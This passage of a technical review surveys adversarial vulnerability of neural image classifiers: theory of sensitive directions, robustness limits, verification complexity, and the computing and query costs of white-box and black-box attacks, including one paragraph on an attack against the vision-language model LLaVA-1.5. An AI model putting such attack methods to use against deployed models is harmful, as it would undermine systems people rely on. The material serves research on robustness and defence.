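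Radhakrishnan and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.97 between the entries of the two matrices on four tasks using photographs of celebrities' faces. Across 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. They proved the conjecture only for special training schemes, such as training one layer at a time in an ensemble of networks.

Another experiment tested whether the matrix identifies pixels that matter. For a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, the matrix's largest entries were around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, whereas replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22.

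Some agreement between the two matrices is unavoidable. By the chain rule, $\nabla f=W^\top g$, where g is the gradient with respect to the first layer's output before its activation. A is therefore $W^\top MW$, where M is the average of $gg^\top$, so A also sends to zero any direction that W sends to zero. This does not explain why the two matrices would rank the remaining directions in the same order.

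### Why depth sharpens the concentration

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the conjecture for networks with L layers and no activation functions, using the power 1/L:

$$W_1^\top W_1=A^{1/L}$$

The derivation assumes gradient flow and balanced starting weights, meaning $W_\ell W_\ell^\top=W_{\ell+1}^\top W_{\ell+1}$ for each pair of neighbouring layers. Gradient flow preserves this balance. Applying the balance condition repeatedly to the innermost pair in $A=W_1^\top\cdots W_L^\top W_L\cdots W_1$ gives $A=(W_1^\top W_1)^L$. Weights that start unbalanced approach balance exponentially fast under weight decay.

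The theorem also suggests why a few directions dominate in deep networks. Suppose the first of three layers stretches one direction by a factor of 2 and three others by a factor of 1. The eigenvalues of $W_1^\top W_1$ are then 4, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an effective dimension of 2.6. Every layer repeats this stretching, so the eigenvalues of A are 64, 1, 1 and 1, and the effective dimension falls to 1.1. A small difference between directions in the weights therefore makes one direction dominate the output almost completely.

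Activation functions break the exact relation. Tansley and colleagues consider the target $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. A network with two hidden units fits it exactly, and

$$W^\top W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights scale all directions equally, but the squared slope of the output is three times as large along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). No power of A is proportional to the identity matrix, yet the entries of A and the identity matrix have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.89. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that the leading directions agree, though it is less likely to arise by chance for large matrices.

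### Tests of the ansatz in 2025 and 2026

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a relation that must hold once training with weight decay λ has converged. At that point, the gradient of the full training objective with respect to W is zero. Multiplying it by $W^\top$ gives

$$W^\top W=-\frac1{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n(\nabla_h\ell_i)\,h_i^\top$$

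where $h_i$ is the layer's input for example i and $\nabla_h\ell_i$ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to it. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this expression generally matched the weights better than the AGOP did.

They also constructed data for which the ansatz fails almost completely. The target is $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$, and all but one in 100,000 examples are the point (1, 1, 0, 0). There, the output has small slopes along the first two inputs and none along the others, so the AGOP is concentrated on the first two. But fitting the rare examples requires large weights on inputs three and four. The cosine similarity between the AGOP and $W^\top W$ was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the new relation. Photograph datasets are less extreme, but rare images could have a similar, smaller effect.

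The two matrices also differ in ordinary training. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) found that in ReLU networks trained for a long time, a small subspace held 83–90% of the AGOP's spectrum but only 29–50% of the squared weights. This subspace is apparently the one the target depends on. The result rules out simple proportionality between the two matrices, but not proportionality to a power of the AGOP, which the paper did not test. In the three-layer example above, the top direction likewise holds 96% of the AGOP's spectrum but 57% of the squared weights.

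*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that when the target depends on one direction, training can make the average gradient outer product (AGOP) almost rank one. It also proves that the AGOP does not determine the hidden weights. For example, four ReLU units with weights ±(0.5, 3) and ±(0.5, −3) can be combined to compute exactly $x_1$. The output does not depend on $x_2$, but $W^\top W$ has diagonal entries of 1 for $x_1$ and 36 for $x_2$. Weight decay discourages large weights that cancel like this, so the match between weights and gradients comes from training, not from the function the network computes.

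*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) examines how training creates or obstructs a compatibility between the two matrices that is weaker than proportionality. The AGOP is still the right matrix for measuring sensitivity because it is computed from the slopes themselves, and the weights are at best a guide to it.

### Errors where the data hardly vary

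Training data constrain a classifier least in directions where the data barely vary. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, analyze how errors in those directions affect a classifier's vulnerability to attack. In their model, the true class depends on the sign of $w_*\cdot x$, but the classifier uses $\hat w\cdot x$. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but leaves the true score $w_*\cdot x$ unchanged.

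Such a perturbation must be perpendicular to $w_*$, so it can exploit only $\hat w_\perp$, the part of $\hat w$ perpendicular to $w_*$. Under an ℓ2 limit ε, it succeeds when $\varepsilon\|\hat w_\perp\|_2\ge|\hat w\cdot x|$. For Gaussian data with covariance Σ, $\hat w\cdot x$ has variance $\hat w^\top\Sigma\hat w$, so the probability that an attack exists is

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|\hat w_\perp\|_2}{\sqrt{\hat w^\top\Sigma\,\hat w}}\right)-1$$

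where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An error in a low-variance direction adds as much to the numerator as one in a high-variance direction, but much less to the denominator.

Suppose the true direction has variance 4, ε is 1, and $\hat w$ has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with $w_*$. The rest of $\hat w$ can lie along a direction with variance 2 or one with variance 0.01.

| Variance along the error | Accuracy | Examples open to a consistent attack |
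|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 61% |

The second classifier is far more accurate and easier to attack. Its error has little effect on natural examples because they barely vary in that direction, but an attacker can change an input by more than natural examples vary. Vilucchio and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations where the variances followed a power law. They also showed that for continuous weight distributions, even the best possible estimator leaves some error when data are limited, so these attacks remain possible.

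A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the analysis can explain which direction is vulnerable but not why a deep network has only a few vulnerable directions. Photographs vary least at high frequencies, so a simple extension of the analysis to images would predict vulnerability at those frequencies. But Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that ImageNet networks have their smallest margins at low frequencies. The comparison isn't decisive, because those margins also include changes along useful directions, which the consistent attacks exclude.

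### A limit for every classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit on robustness that assumes nothing about training, architecture or data. They consider every possible n × n image with h colour channels and a fixed number of bits per value. A classifier divides these images into classes, at most one of which can contain more than half of them. In every other class, the share of images whose classification cannot be changed by altering at most $2+c\,n\sqrt h$ values is less than $2e^{-2c^2}$, for any c > 0.

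With c = 1.5, that share is 2.2%. For the other 97.8%, changing at most 85 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image is enough, or 583 of the 150,528 in an ImageNet-sized one. A second theorem, for ℓ2 distance and 8-bit values, gives distances for the same share of about 3.4 for the CIFAR-sized image and 6.0 for the ImageNet-sized one. The ImageNet distance is close to the ℓ2 length of a perturbation that changes every value by the usual 4/255.

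The proof treats images as points in a network, with a link between any two that differ in exactly one value. An isoperimetric theorem limits how small the boundary of a set can be for its size. In this network, it implies that adding every image within 85 steps of a set makes the set at least 45 times as large, as long as the result fills no more than half the space. If an image withstands 85 changes, every image within 85 steps of it is in the same class. The set of all such images in a class can therefore be enlarged by 85 steps and still fit inside the class, so under the same size condition, these images make up at most 1/45 of the class.

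The theorem implies that sensitivity exists, but not that it is concentrated in a few directions. A classifier that adds up all the pixel values and checks whether the total is above half the maximum has only one sensitive direction, overall brightness. Dai and Gifford use this classifier to show that their first bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor at a fixed bit depth. The theorem also applies to a classifier that labels every image at random, which has boundaries in practically every direction.

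The bound also covers many images that nobody would want to classify. Almost all possible images look like static, and photographs are such a small share that all of them could belong to the robust 2.2%. Dai and Gifford point out that the bound applies to human judgement too, and illustrate this with a line drawing of a parachute laid over another picture. The drawing changes few pixels but is easy to see, so a perturbation can be small by their measure without producing an adversarial example.

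### Which results compete

Dai and Gifford's theorem is consistent with the robust networks that Frei and colleagues and Li and colleagues construct, because those networks are robust only at examples from the clusters, which fill a negligible part of the space. The isoperimetric bound is compatible with every account of training in this section.

The feature-averaging and margin results give the same attack direction under different conditions. Li and colleagues describe the weights after a finite number of training steps from small initial weights, while Frei and colleagues describe the limit of training from any starting point that leads to a good fit. The AGOP measures the concentration that both results predict.

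The three accounts disagree mainly about where the sensitive directions lie. In the cluster data, the averaging direction is among those along which the examples vary most, and networks trained on the same data should share it. In the linear analysis, the most vulnerable directions are those of low variance, while leftover initial weights make a network sensitive along directions in which the data don't vary at all. Perturbations that transfer between networks support the first account, whereas Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool only their target, fit the last one better. One network could have all three weaknesses. Comparing the gradient covariance of trained image classifiers with the principal components of their training images would show how much each contributes.

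## Computing cost for an attacker who has the network

An attacker needs only one perturbation that changes the class of one image, and can find it without knowing which directions dominate or why. Researchers who study sensitivity usually want a map of all the sensitive directions, at one image or across a dataset. Developers who want a guarantee need to know the smallest harmful change, or to prove that no change within a set size limit changes the class. These tasks require vastly different amounts of computation, and it is easy to mistake the difficulty of a proof for the difficulty of an attack.

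### Counting passes

When an attacker has the weights, the natural unit of computation is a pass through the network. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and a gradient needs one of each, so computing a gradient takes about as much arithmetic as three classifications. PGD with K steps takes K gradients. A full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, and a pooled spectrum takes a full Jacobian for each image.

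| Computation on ImageNet pictures | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 1 | 1 |
| PGD with 10 steps | 10 | 10 |
| Full Jacobian of one picture | 1 | 1,000 |
| Gradient covariance of one output, 10,000 pictures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Full Jacobians of 10,000 pictures | 10,000 | 10 million |

Even the Jacobian in the last row describes the network's sensitivity only partly, because it contains only first derivatives. Computing the full matrix of second derivatives for a single logit would take about 150,000 more matrix-vector products per image, each requiring a few passes through the network. Paiton and colleagues found dozens of short paths from each CIFAR-10 image to the decision boundary, but had to search for each one separately.

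An attacker can use part of such a map with little extra computation. The attack in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* steers a picture's internal representation towards directions that the layers' weight matrices shrink almost to zero. Against LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes pictures in words, it took 2.61 × 10¹³ operations, compared with 2.69 × 10¹³ for an attack that only raises the ordinary loss.

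### How few steps an attack needs

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) counted the steps PGD takes on ImageNet when each pixel value can change by up to 4/255, in steps of 1/255. Fooling an undefended ResNet-50 took a median of three steps. Three steps can change a pixel value by at most 3/255, so the typical attack succeeded before it reached the limit. A forward pass through ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion multiplications and a backward pass about twice that, so a three-step attack takes under 40 billion, which an ordinary graphics card can do in well under a second.

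PGD fools defended networks on fewer images, but when it succeeds it still usually needs only a few steps. Across twelve robust networks, it took a median of two or three steps on the images where it succeeded, and an average of between three and eight. On the others it could use all 1,000 permitted steps. Testing a robust ConvNeXt-L on the 50,000 ImageNet test images took 29.1 million steps. Judging by the published averages, only about 35,000 of those steps, or 0.12%, were spent on the roughly 9,700 images where PGD succeeded. An attacker who gave up on each image after ten steps would keep most of the successes while using about 1% of the steps.

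Someone measuring robustness can't stop so early, because the attack succeeds on a few images only after hundreds of steps. Doldo and colleagues reduced the computation by detecting loops. Each step of PGD with a fixed step size depends only on the current perturbation, so if the attack returns to one it has already tried, it will repeat the same loop forever. Stopping at that point removed 91% of the steps for the ConvNeXt-L and left its measured accuracy unchanged, although the saving was under 2% for two CIFAR-100 networks. Once this attack loops, it will never succeed on that image, but another attack still might.

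Other evaluators use cruder ways to reduce the computation needed to test a network. Wang tested only a quarter of the CIFAR test images and cut the attack from 100 steps to 40. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack, BETA, that gives estimates similar to AutoAttack's and runs 5.11 times faster on average.

### Proving that no attack works

A proof of robustness has to cover every permitted perturbation. This is hard in a ReLU network because some units are switched on by some perturbations and off by others. With n such units there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states, and the network is linear within each. Verification programs use branch and bound, which splits the problem on one unit at a time and discards a branch when a quickly computed bound rules out a change of class inside it. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for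 Neural Networks* (2025) first runs a 10-step PGD attack, since a successful attack settles the question without a search. Otherwise, it searches for up to 60 or 300 seconds. The search would always reach an answer given unlimited time, but it sometimes hits the time limit first.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the size of network that verifiers can handle. The competition allowed 100 seconds per image for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. Its vision transformers had only two or three layers, were about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10, and were tested with input changes of at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit. One team of entrants notes that a single proof can take several days.

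Many proofs about small networks are much easier than the count of 2ⁿ suggests. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ran a leading verifier on robustness questions about circuits (parts of a network), with a limit of 45 seconds. About 1% of the questions timed out for a CIFAR-10 network and 5% for one that steers taxiing aircraft. *FocusBranch* (2026) checks whether networks are safe from attacks that may change a few pixels by any amount. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels out of 784, yet the program proved 2,799 of 3,189 cases safe, nearly all with a limit of half an hour or an hour each. It succeeded in 99.8% of cases with three pixels, and less often with more.

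Proving that no change within a size limit alters the classification gets harder as the limit approaches the true distance to the boundary. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) timed an exact solver on parts of the problem for one handwritten digit and a network with six layers of 500 units. Calls averaged 1.4 seconds at a limit of 0.035 and 44.6 seconds at 0.1, close to the roughly 0.11 at which an attack succeeds. Finding the exact smallest change requires solving the problem at the true distance, where it is hardest.

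### Attacks in the worst case

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove how hard these problems can become. They use two problem classes from complexity theory, the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given ℓ∞ limit is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here, checking only requires running the classifier and measuring the change. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known method solves every instance of one quickly. Proving that no adversarial example exists within the limit is just as hard in the worst case.

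Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a classifier. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

- Each variable becomes a pixel, which counts as true if its value is above ½ and false otherwise.
- The network evaluates the clauses using steps from 0 to 1, each built from the difference between two ReLUs.
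- The starting image is uniform grey, with every pixel at ½. The limit is also ½, so the attacker may choose any image at all.
- The network puts the grey image in class 0. It puts any other image in class 1 if its pixels satisfy every clause, and in class 0 if they don't.

An adversarial example for the grey image is therefore a solution to the puzzle. A fast attack that never missed an adversarial example would solve every such puzzle quickly. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of test networks built on the same idea. The set encodes 100 formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas are solvable. Its purpose is to catch verifiers that give wrong answers.

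The theorem describes the worst case over all possible networks. Networks trained on photographs don't encode logic puzzles, and following the gradient of an undefended one usually reaches the decision boundary within a few steps. The theorem also applies only to methods that always succeed, but an attacker can tolerate some failures.

### Why robust training is harder still

The second class, Σ₂ᵖ, contains questions of the form "is there an A such that, for every B, some quickly checkable condition holds?" Robust training fits this pattern: are there weights such that, for every permitted perturbation, the class stays the same? A proposed set of weights isn't quick to check, because checking it means ruling out every perturbation. Σ₂ᵖ includes all of NP, and most theorists believe it is strictly larger. If they are right, even a machine that solved any NP problem in one step couldn't solve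 every problem in Σ₂ᵖ quickly.

Marro and Lombardi prove that finding robust weights is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single image. They again start from a logical formula, but turn some of its variables into weights, which can only be 0 or 1, and the rest into pixels. Robust weights exist exactly when some setting of the weight variables makes the formula false whatever the pixels are.

The theorem depends on the restriction on the weights because it doesn't require the classifier to be accurate. Without the restriction, setting all the weights in the last layer to zero would make an ordinary network robust. The problem is hard only for networks whose permitted weights rule out such trivial solutions. Requiring accuracy would also rule them out in practice, but the proof doesn't directly cover that case.

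Marro and Lombardi suggest that the gap between the two classes explains why attackers keep breaking new defences, including defensive distillation, several detectors of adversarial examples, and combinations of weak defences. This may be right, but worst-case results can't establish it. Marro and Lombardi also mention a simpler explanation, which is that an attacker can concentrate on one image while a defender has to protect a large part of image space.

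### Seven quick attacks against an exact solver

In the same paper, Marro and Lombardi measured how much an attacker loses by not solving the problem exactly. They trained small networks, with 1,922 to 79,510 parameters, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran seven quick methods on each image: DeepFool, PGD, the gradient-sign step, three other iterative attacks and random noise. They then took the closest adversarial example found by any method and compared its ℓ∞ distance with the true minimum from an exact solver.

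| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate, slow settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Average overestimate, fast settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Slow settings, within 1/255 of the true distance | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| One attack alone, slow settings | 10.98% (PGD) | 6.11% (DeepFool) |

Overestimating the distance by 5% makes very little difference to an attacker. With a limit of 8/255, the attacker would miss only images whose true distance is between about 7.6/255 and 8/255. Extra computing hardly helped, since the slow settings did slightly worse than the fast ones on CIFAR-10. Adding the gradient-sign step and the random noise to the other five methods brought no measurable improvement.

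The fast attacks took about 8 hours on one desktop computer with a modest graphics card. The rest of the work, including the exact solver, the slow attacks and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. That total doesn't show how much of the time went to the solver. The solver also had a head start because it used the attacks' results as an upper limit on the distance.

Marro and Lombardi's averages exclude the hardest cases, the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the solver failed to prove that it had found the minimum. Their networks were also much smaller and less accurate than current ones. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, over 300 times as many as their largest network, and none of their CIFAR-10 networks was more than 56% accurate. The gap could be wider for large networks, but measuring it would require an exact solver that works at that size.

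### Does costly analysis protect a classifier?

A full analysis of a network takes a lot of computation, but an attack on one picture can take only seconds. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) argues that computing demands hinder attacks on an unusual type of classifier, which first fits a small network to each picture and then classifies that network's weights. An attacker has to differentiate through the fitting as well. The full AutoAttack suite took 427 seconds per picture on a 2018 graphics card, but the paper's own attacks did comparable damage in roughly 11 seconds. That is slow for an attack but fast enough for someone who wants to alter one picture.

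An attacker doesn't need to run most of the heaviest calculations in this field. The Monte Carlo integrals that confined Zhang and Meng to small networks average over all of image space, and the defender does the extra computation in Johnson and Rim's Householder training. Pooling calculations across many images can even reduce the work of an attack, because applying a finished universal perturbation to a new picture takes one addition per pixel value and no passes through the network.

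Masked gradients are more likely to protect a network, because they mislead the attacker's quick gradient calculation. But an attacker can get around them without extra computation. Against ConjMask, a different loss was enough, with the same kind of gradient steps. Masked gradients have been more reliable at misleading people who measure robustness than at stopping attackers.

### Checking every image on arrival

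Marro and Lombardi themselves offer a counterexample to the attacker's advantage, a defence called Counter-Attack that runs while the classifier is in use. The system attacks each incoming image, searching for a change of size ε or less that alters its class. If it finds one, it flags the image and passes it to a person or a slower model.

This works because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker moves an image x by at most ε to an image x′ with a different class. Then x is within ε of x′ and has a different class, so the system's own attack on x′ will succeed and the system will flag x′. If the system uses an exact solver, it will catch every attack within ε.

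An attacker who may change the image by more than ε has to find a misclassified image with no change of class within ε of it. This problem again has the form "is there an A such that, for every B", and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Running the defence is NP-hard, so the attacker has the harder task here. The defender can only get this advantage with a slow classifier, because an adversarial example for a fast classifier is quick to check, so attacking one is never harder than NP.

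An exact solver can't handle a modern network, so the system would have to use something like PGD, which could miss some adversarial examples. Pictures that resist the attack take the most computation to check. If the system allowed 1,000 gradient steps, classifying such a picture would take about 3,000 times as much computation as it would without the check. Even with Doldo and colleagues' shortcut, the average picture would take about 200 times as much on the robust ConvNeXt-L.

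The system would also flag many unaltered pictures. At a limit of 8/255, it would flag nearly all of them for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and at least a fifth for the best network on the public leaderboard. Marro and Lombardi add that fooling the system should be easy when the attacker's limit is much larger than ε. An attack that keeps altering the picture after the class has changed may well be enough.

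### Cryptography on both sides

Cryptography can make attacks infeasible for anyone with limited computing power. Marro and Lombardi cite a construction by Garg and colleagues (2020) in which every legitimate input must carry a valid digital signature, so an attacker who changed the input would have to forge a new one. The protection comes from the signature, and the classifier remains as sensitive to pixel changes as before. It would help only where a trusted source signs each picture. It would not stop someone from sticking a printed pattern on a road sign, because the camera that photographs the sign would give the picture a valid signature.

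Other constructions use cryptography against the defender. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) describes one from earlier work, in which each example is a long coded message followed by a single bit that states the class. The message also determines the class, but no fast program can learn to read it. An ordinary classifier reads the last bit and is always right until an attacker flips that bit. A robust classifier exists in principle, because the code can tolerate a few errors, but running it would require breaking the cryptography.

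### Model size and the number of sensitive features

Döttling and colleagues also prove a direct link between a model's size and the number of features it can be sensitive to. In their problem, each example has n features, and each feature is an encrypted copy of the same class label, 0 or 1. Every feature has its own secret key, a random string of ℓ bits that is far longer than an example. A classifier can use a feature only if its model contains that feature's key.

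Random keys can't be compressed, so a model has room for only so many. If its size is at most

$$(k+1)\,\ell-\lambda$$

bits, where λ is a comparatively small security allowance, the classifier can be sensitive to at most k features. With keys of 10 billion bits, a model of 35 billion bits can be sensitive to no more than three.

An attacker can find the three features the classifier is sensitive to by testing features one at a time. The attacker replaces a feature with an encryption of the opposite label in many examples and measures the classifier's accuracy. If accuracy hardly changes, the classifier does not rely on that feature, and the attacker leaves the replacement in place and tests the next one. If accuracy shifts, the attacker restores the feature and marks it as sensitive. Replacing only the marked features in a new example then changes the classifier's answer.

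The procedure is efficient in theory because the computation it needs grows as a power of n, but the total can still be large. The measurements have to be precise enough that n small errors don't add up to a large one, which takes trillions of classifications for 10,000 features and a nearly perfect classifier.

Sensitivity to only a few features is a weakness in this setting. A model large enough to store all the keys can decrypt every feature and take a majority vote, which is robust as long as the attacker can change fewer than half of the features. A small model can also be robust if its developer knows in advance which features the attacker can't change, because it needs the key to only one of those. The small model fails when the attacker's limits become known only after training.

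The proof assumes that the keys are independent and random and cannot be compressed. Patterns in photographs overlap and are often redundant, and one convolutional filter can respond to the same pattern anywhere in an image. The theorem therefore does not limit how many directions an image classifier of a given size can be sensitive to.

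## Query cost for an attacker who sees only outputs

An attacker without the weights has to measure slopes by querying the model, and each query tests only one direction. Knowing which directions to test saves queries, so it matters more to this attacker than to one with the weights that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions.

### Query arithmetic

Estimating the slopes by finite differences, one pixel value at a time, takes 150,528 queries for an ImageNet picture, plus one for the unaltered picture. Three PGD steps typically fool an undefended ResNet-50, and estimating the slopes for all three would take about 450,000 queries.

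If the attacker knows k perpendicular directions to which the classifier is sensitive, k + 1 queries are enough to estimate the part of the gradient that lies in their span. Let ρ be the length of that part as a fraction of the gradient's full length. If the gradient stays constant, a perturbation confined to the span must be at least 1/ρ times as long as the shortest unrestricted one to change the output by the same amount. Using fewer directions takes fewer queries but usually captures less of the gradient.

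Low spatial frequencies offer a good compromise. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) tests an attack that uses the true gradients of a ResNet-50 but perturbs only the lowest frequencies. The perturbation lengths below are calculated from the paper's average squared errors, and the last column applies the random-subspace baseline to the length in the first row.

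| Dimensions searched | Queries per full estimate | Success rate | ℓ2 length | Expected length, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 150,529 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2,352 | 2,353 | 100% | 3.2 | 16 |
| 588 | 589 | 95.5% | 4.9 | 33 |
| 147 | 148 | 56.0% | 4.8 | 65 |

With 2,352 dimensions, an estimate takes a sixty-fourth as many queries as it does in the full input space, and the perturbation is only 1.6 times as long. With 147 dimensions, the attack fails on nearly half of the images.

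Attackers can also use fewer queries by accepting a rough estimate of the gradient. If they test B random perpendicular directions within an n-dimensional subspace, the cosine between their estimate and the true gradient is about $\rho\sqrt{B/n}$, where ρ is the fraction of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace. The number of queries needed for a given cosine is therefore proportional to $n/\rho^2$. A random subspace doesn't reduce this number, because its ρ² is about n/d, where d is the dimension of the full input space. A subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions and half of the gradient's length has ρ² = 1/4, so it cuts the queries by a factor of four.

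Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, prove a similar formula for attackers who see only labels, with an extra factor of about 0.8. For 100 queries on a full-size ImageNet picture, the formula gives a cosine of 0.02. They say the subspace in the last example raises this to about 0.06, but their formula gives 0.04.

### Scores, labels and transferred perturbations

A score-based attacker sees probabilities or other confidence scores, so it can tell whether a small change helped even when the predicted class stays the same. A label-only attacker sees a difference only when a change crosses the decision boundary. Label-only attacks usually start from an image that the classifier already assigns to a different class from the original, then move it towards the original while keeping it just on the wrong side of the boundary. They test small changes there to estimate the boundary's orientation.

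According to the formula in *QEBA*, an attacker who sees only labels needs only about 57% more queries than one who sees scores to estimate the gradient equally well. Having to start with a very large perturbation and shrink it over many rounds of estimates is a bigger disadvantage.

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and submits only the finished image to the target. If the substitute is a public network, the attacker may not need to query the target beforehand. Some attackers instead train the substitute on the target's outputs, which requires queries.

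Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. *ZOO* (2017) tested it on CIFAR-10 with a substitute of the same architecture as the target. One gradient-sign step, with a very large ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, succeeded 76.1% of the time when any wrong class counted, but only 11.5% of the time when the attacker chose the class. The score-based attack in the same paper used small perturbations and succeeded 100% of the time for any wrong class and 96.8% for a chosen one. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that confining perturbations to low frequencies helped them transfer to defended networks, but not when the attacker chose the class.

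### From hundreds of thousands of queries to hundreds

*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) searched for influential pixels by trial and error. The attack changed about 0.5% of the pixels in an ImageNet picture and needed both the top labels and the true class's probability.

*ZOO* estimated gradients by finite differences, querying the network with each color value slightly raised and then slightly lowered. A full gradient for a 299 × 299 picture would take 536,406 queries, or about three hours at 20 milliseconds per query. The attack therefore updated 128 values at a time and searched only perturbations enlarged from a 32 × 32 grid, which reduced the number of dimensions from 268,203 to 3,072. It fooled an Inception-v3 network on 88.9% of 150 pictures, with at most 384,000 queries per picture.

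*ZOO* later got the network to classify one of the failures, a picture of a bagel, as a grand piano, but only by enlarging the grid in stages to 128 × 128. The first success took about 3.9 million queries.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) estimates the gradient by adding random noise patterns to the picture instead of changing one pixel at a time, a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). Each estimate uses 50 queries, one for each pattern in 25 opposite pairs. By the formula above, such an estimate has a cosine of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. The attack still made the classifier output the attacker's chosen class for 99.2% of pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps. Many poor estimates can together produce a successful attack because their errors mostly point in unrelated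 directions.

This attack needed far more queries when the attacker saw less of the classifier's output. The median rose to 49,624 queries with only the top class and its score, and to 2.7 million with only the label. To replace each score, the label-only version had to count how many of 50 copies of the image with random noise added still received the target label, which accounts for nearly all of the second increase.

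Guo, Frank and Weinberger restricted two existing attacks to low-frequency changes. The median number of queries for NES fell from 22,389 to 12,444 on a ResNet-50. For the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label and takes random steps along the decision boundary, the median fell from 4,020 to 1,128.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, an attack that doesn't estimate gradients. SimBA changes one randomly chosen pixel value or frequency component by a fixed amount and keeps the change if the true class's probability falls. Otherwise it tries the opposite change. In tests on a ResNet-50, one of the two changes lowered that probability for 73% of pixel values and 98% of low-frequency components.

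| Attack on ImageNet pictures | What the attacker sees | Goal | Queries | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 | Scores | Any wrong class | At most 384,000 | ℓ2 average 1.20 |
| NES, 2018 | Scores | Chosen class | Median 11,550 | ℓ∞ up to 0.05 |
| NES, 2018 | Label | Chosen class | Median 2.7 million | ℓ∞ up to 0.05 |
| Low-frequency boundary attack, 2018 | Label | Any wrong class | Median 1,128 | ℓ2 up to 12.3 |
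| SimBA, pixels, 2019 | Scores | Any wrong class | Median 944 | ℓ2 average 3.98 |
| SimBA, low frequencies, 2019 | Scores | Any wrong class | Median 582 | ℓ2 average 3.06 |

Query counts fell by less than the difference between the first and last rows, because the later attacks allow larger perturbations. Counts for the same attack also vary between papers. Guo, Frank and Weinberger needed an average of 14,217 queries for the ordinary boundary attack to reach a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 6.98. The SimBA paper lists 123,407 queries for a length of 5.98, a count taken from another team's tests. Dohmatob and colleagues misreport SimBA's average number of queries, 1,665, as the number of coordinates it changes.

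When SimBA aimed for a chosen class, searching over low frequencies instead of pixels lowered the median from 7,038 queries to 4,854, but the search still failed on about 2.5% of pictures after 60,000 queries. Searching over pixels eventually succeeded on all of them. On CIFAR-10, where pictures have far fewer dimensions, using low frequencies did not reduce the number of queries.

Later work found other ways to reduce the number of queries. *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) used correlations between the gradient's values at different pixels to estimate it from fewer samples. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) found that some score-based attacks drift between wrong classes, and that committing early to the leading wrong class raised success rates by up to 27 percentage points. This didn't help attacks whose loss already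 compares the true class with its closest rival, so the gain comes partly from correcting a poor choice of loss.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report label-only attacks that use fewer queries than 13 earlier methods, but they still call the number of queries needed a major obstacle in practice (*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*).

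### Subspaces learned from other networks

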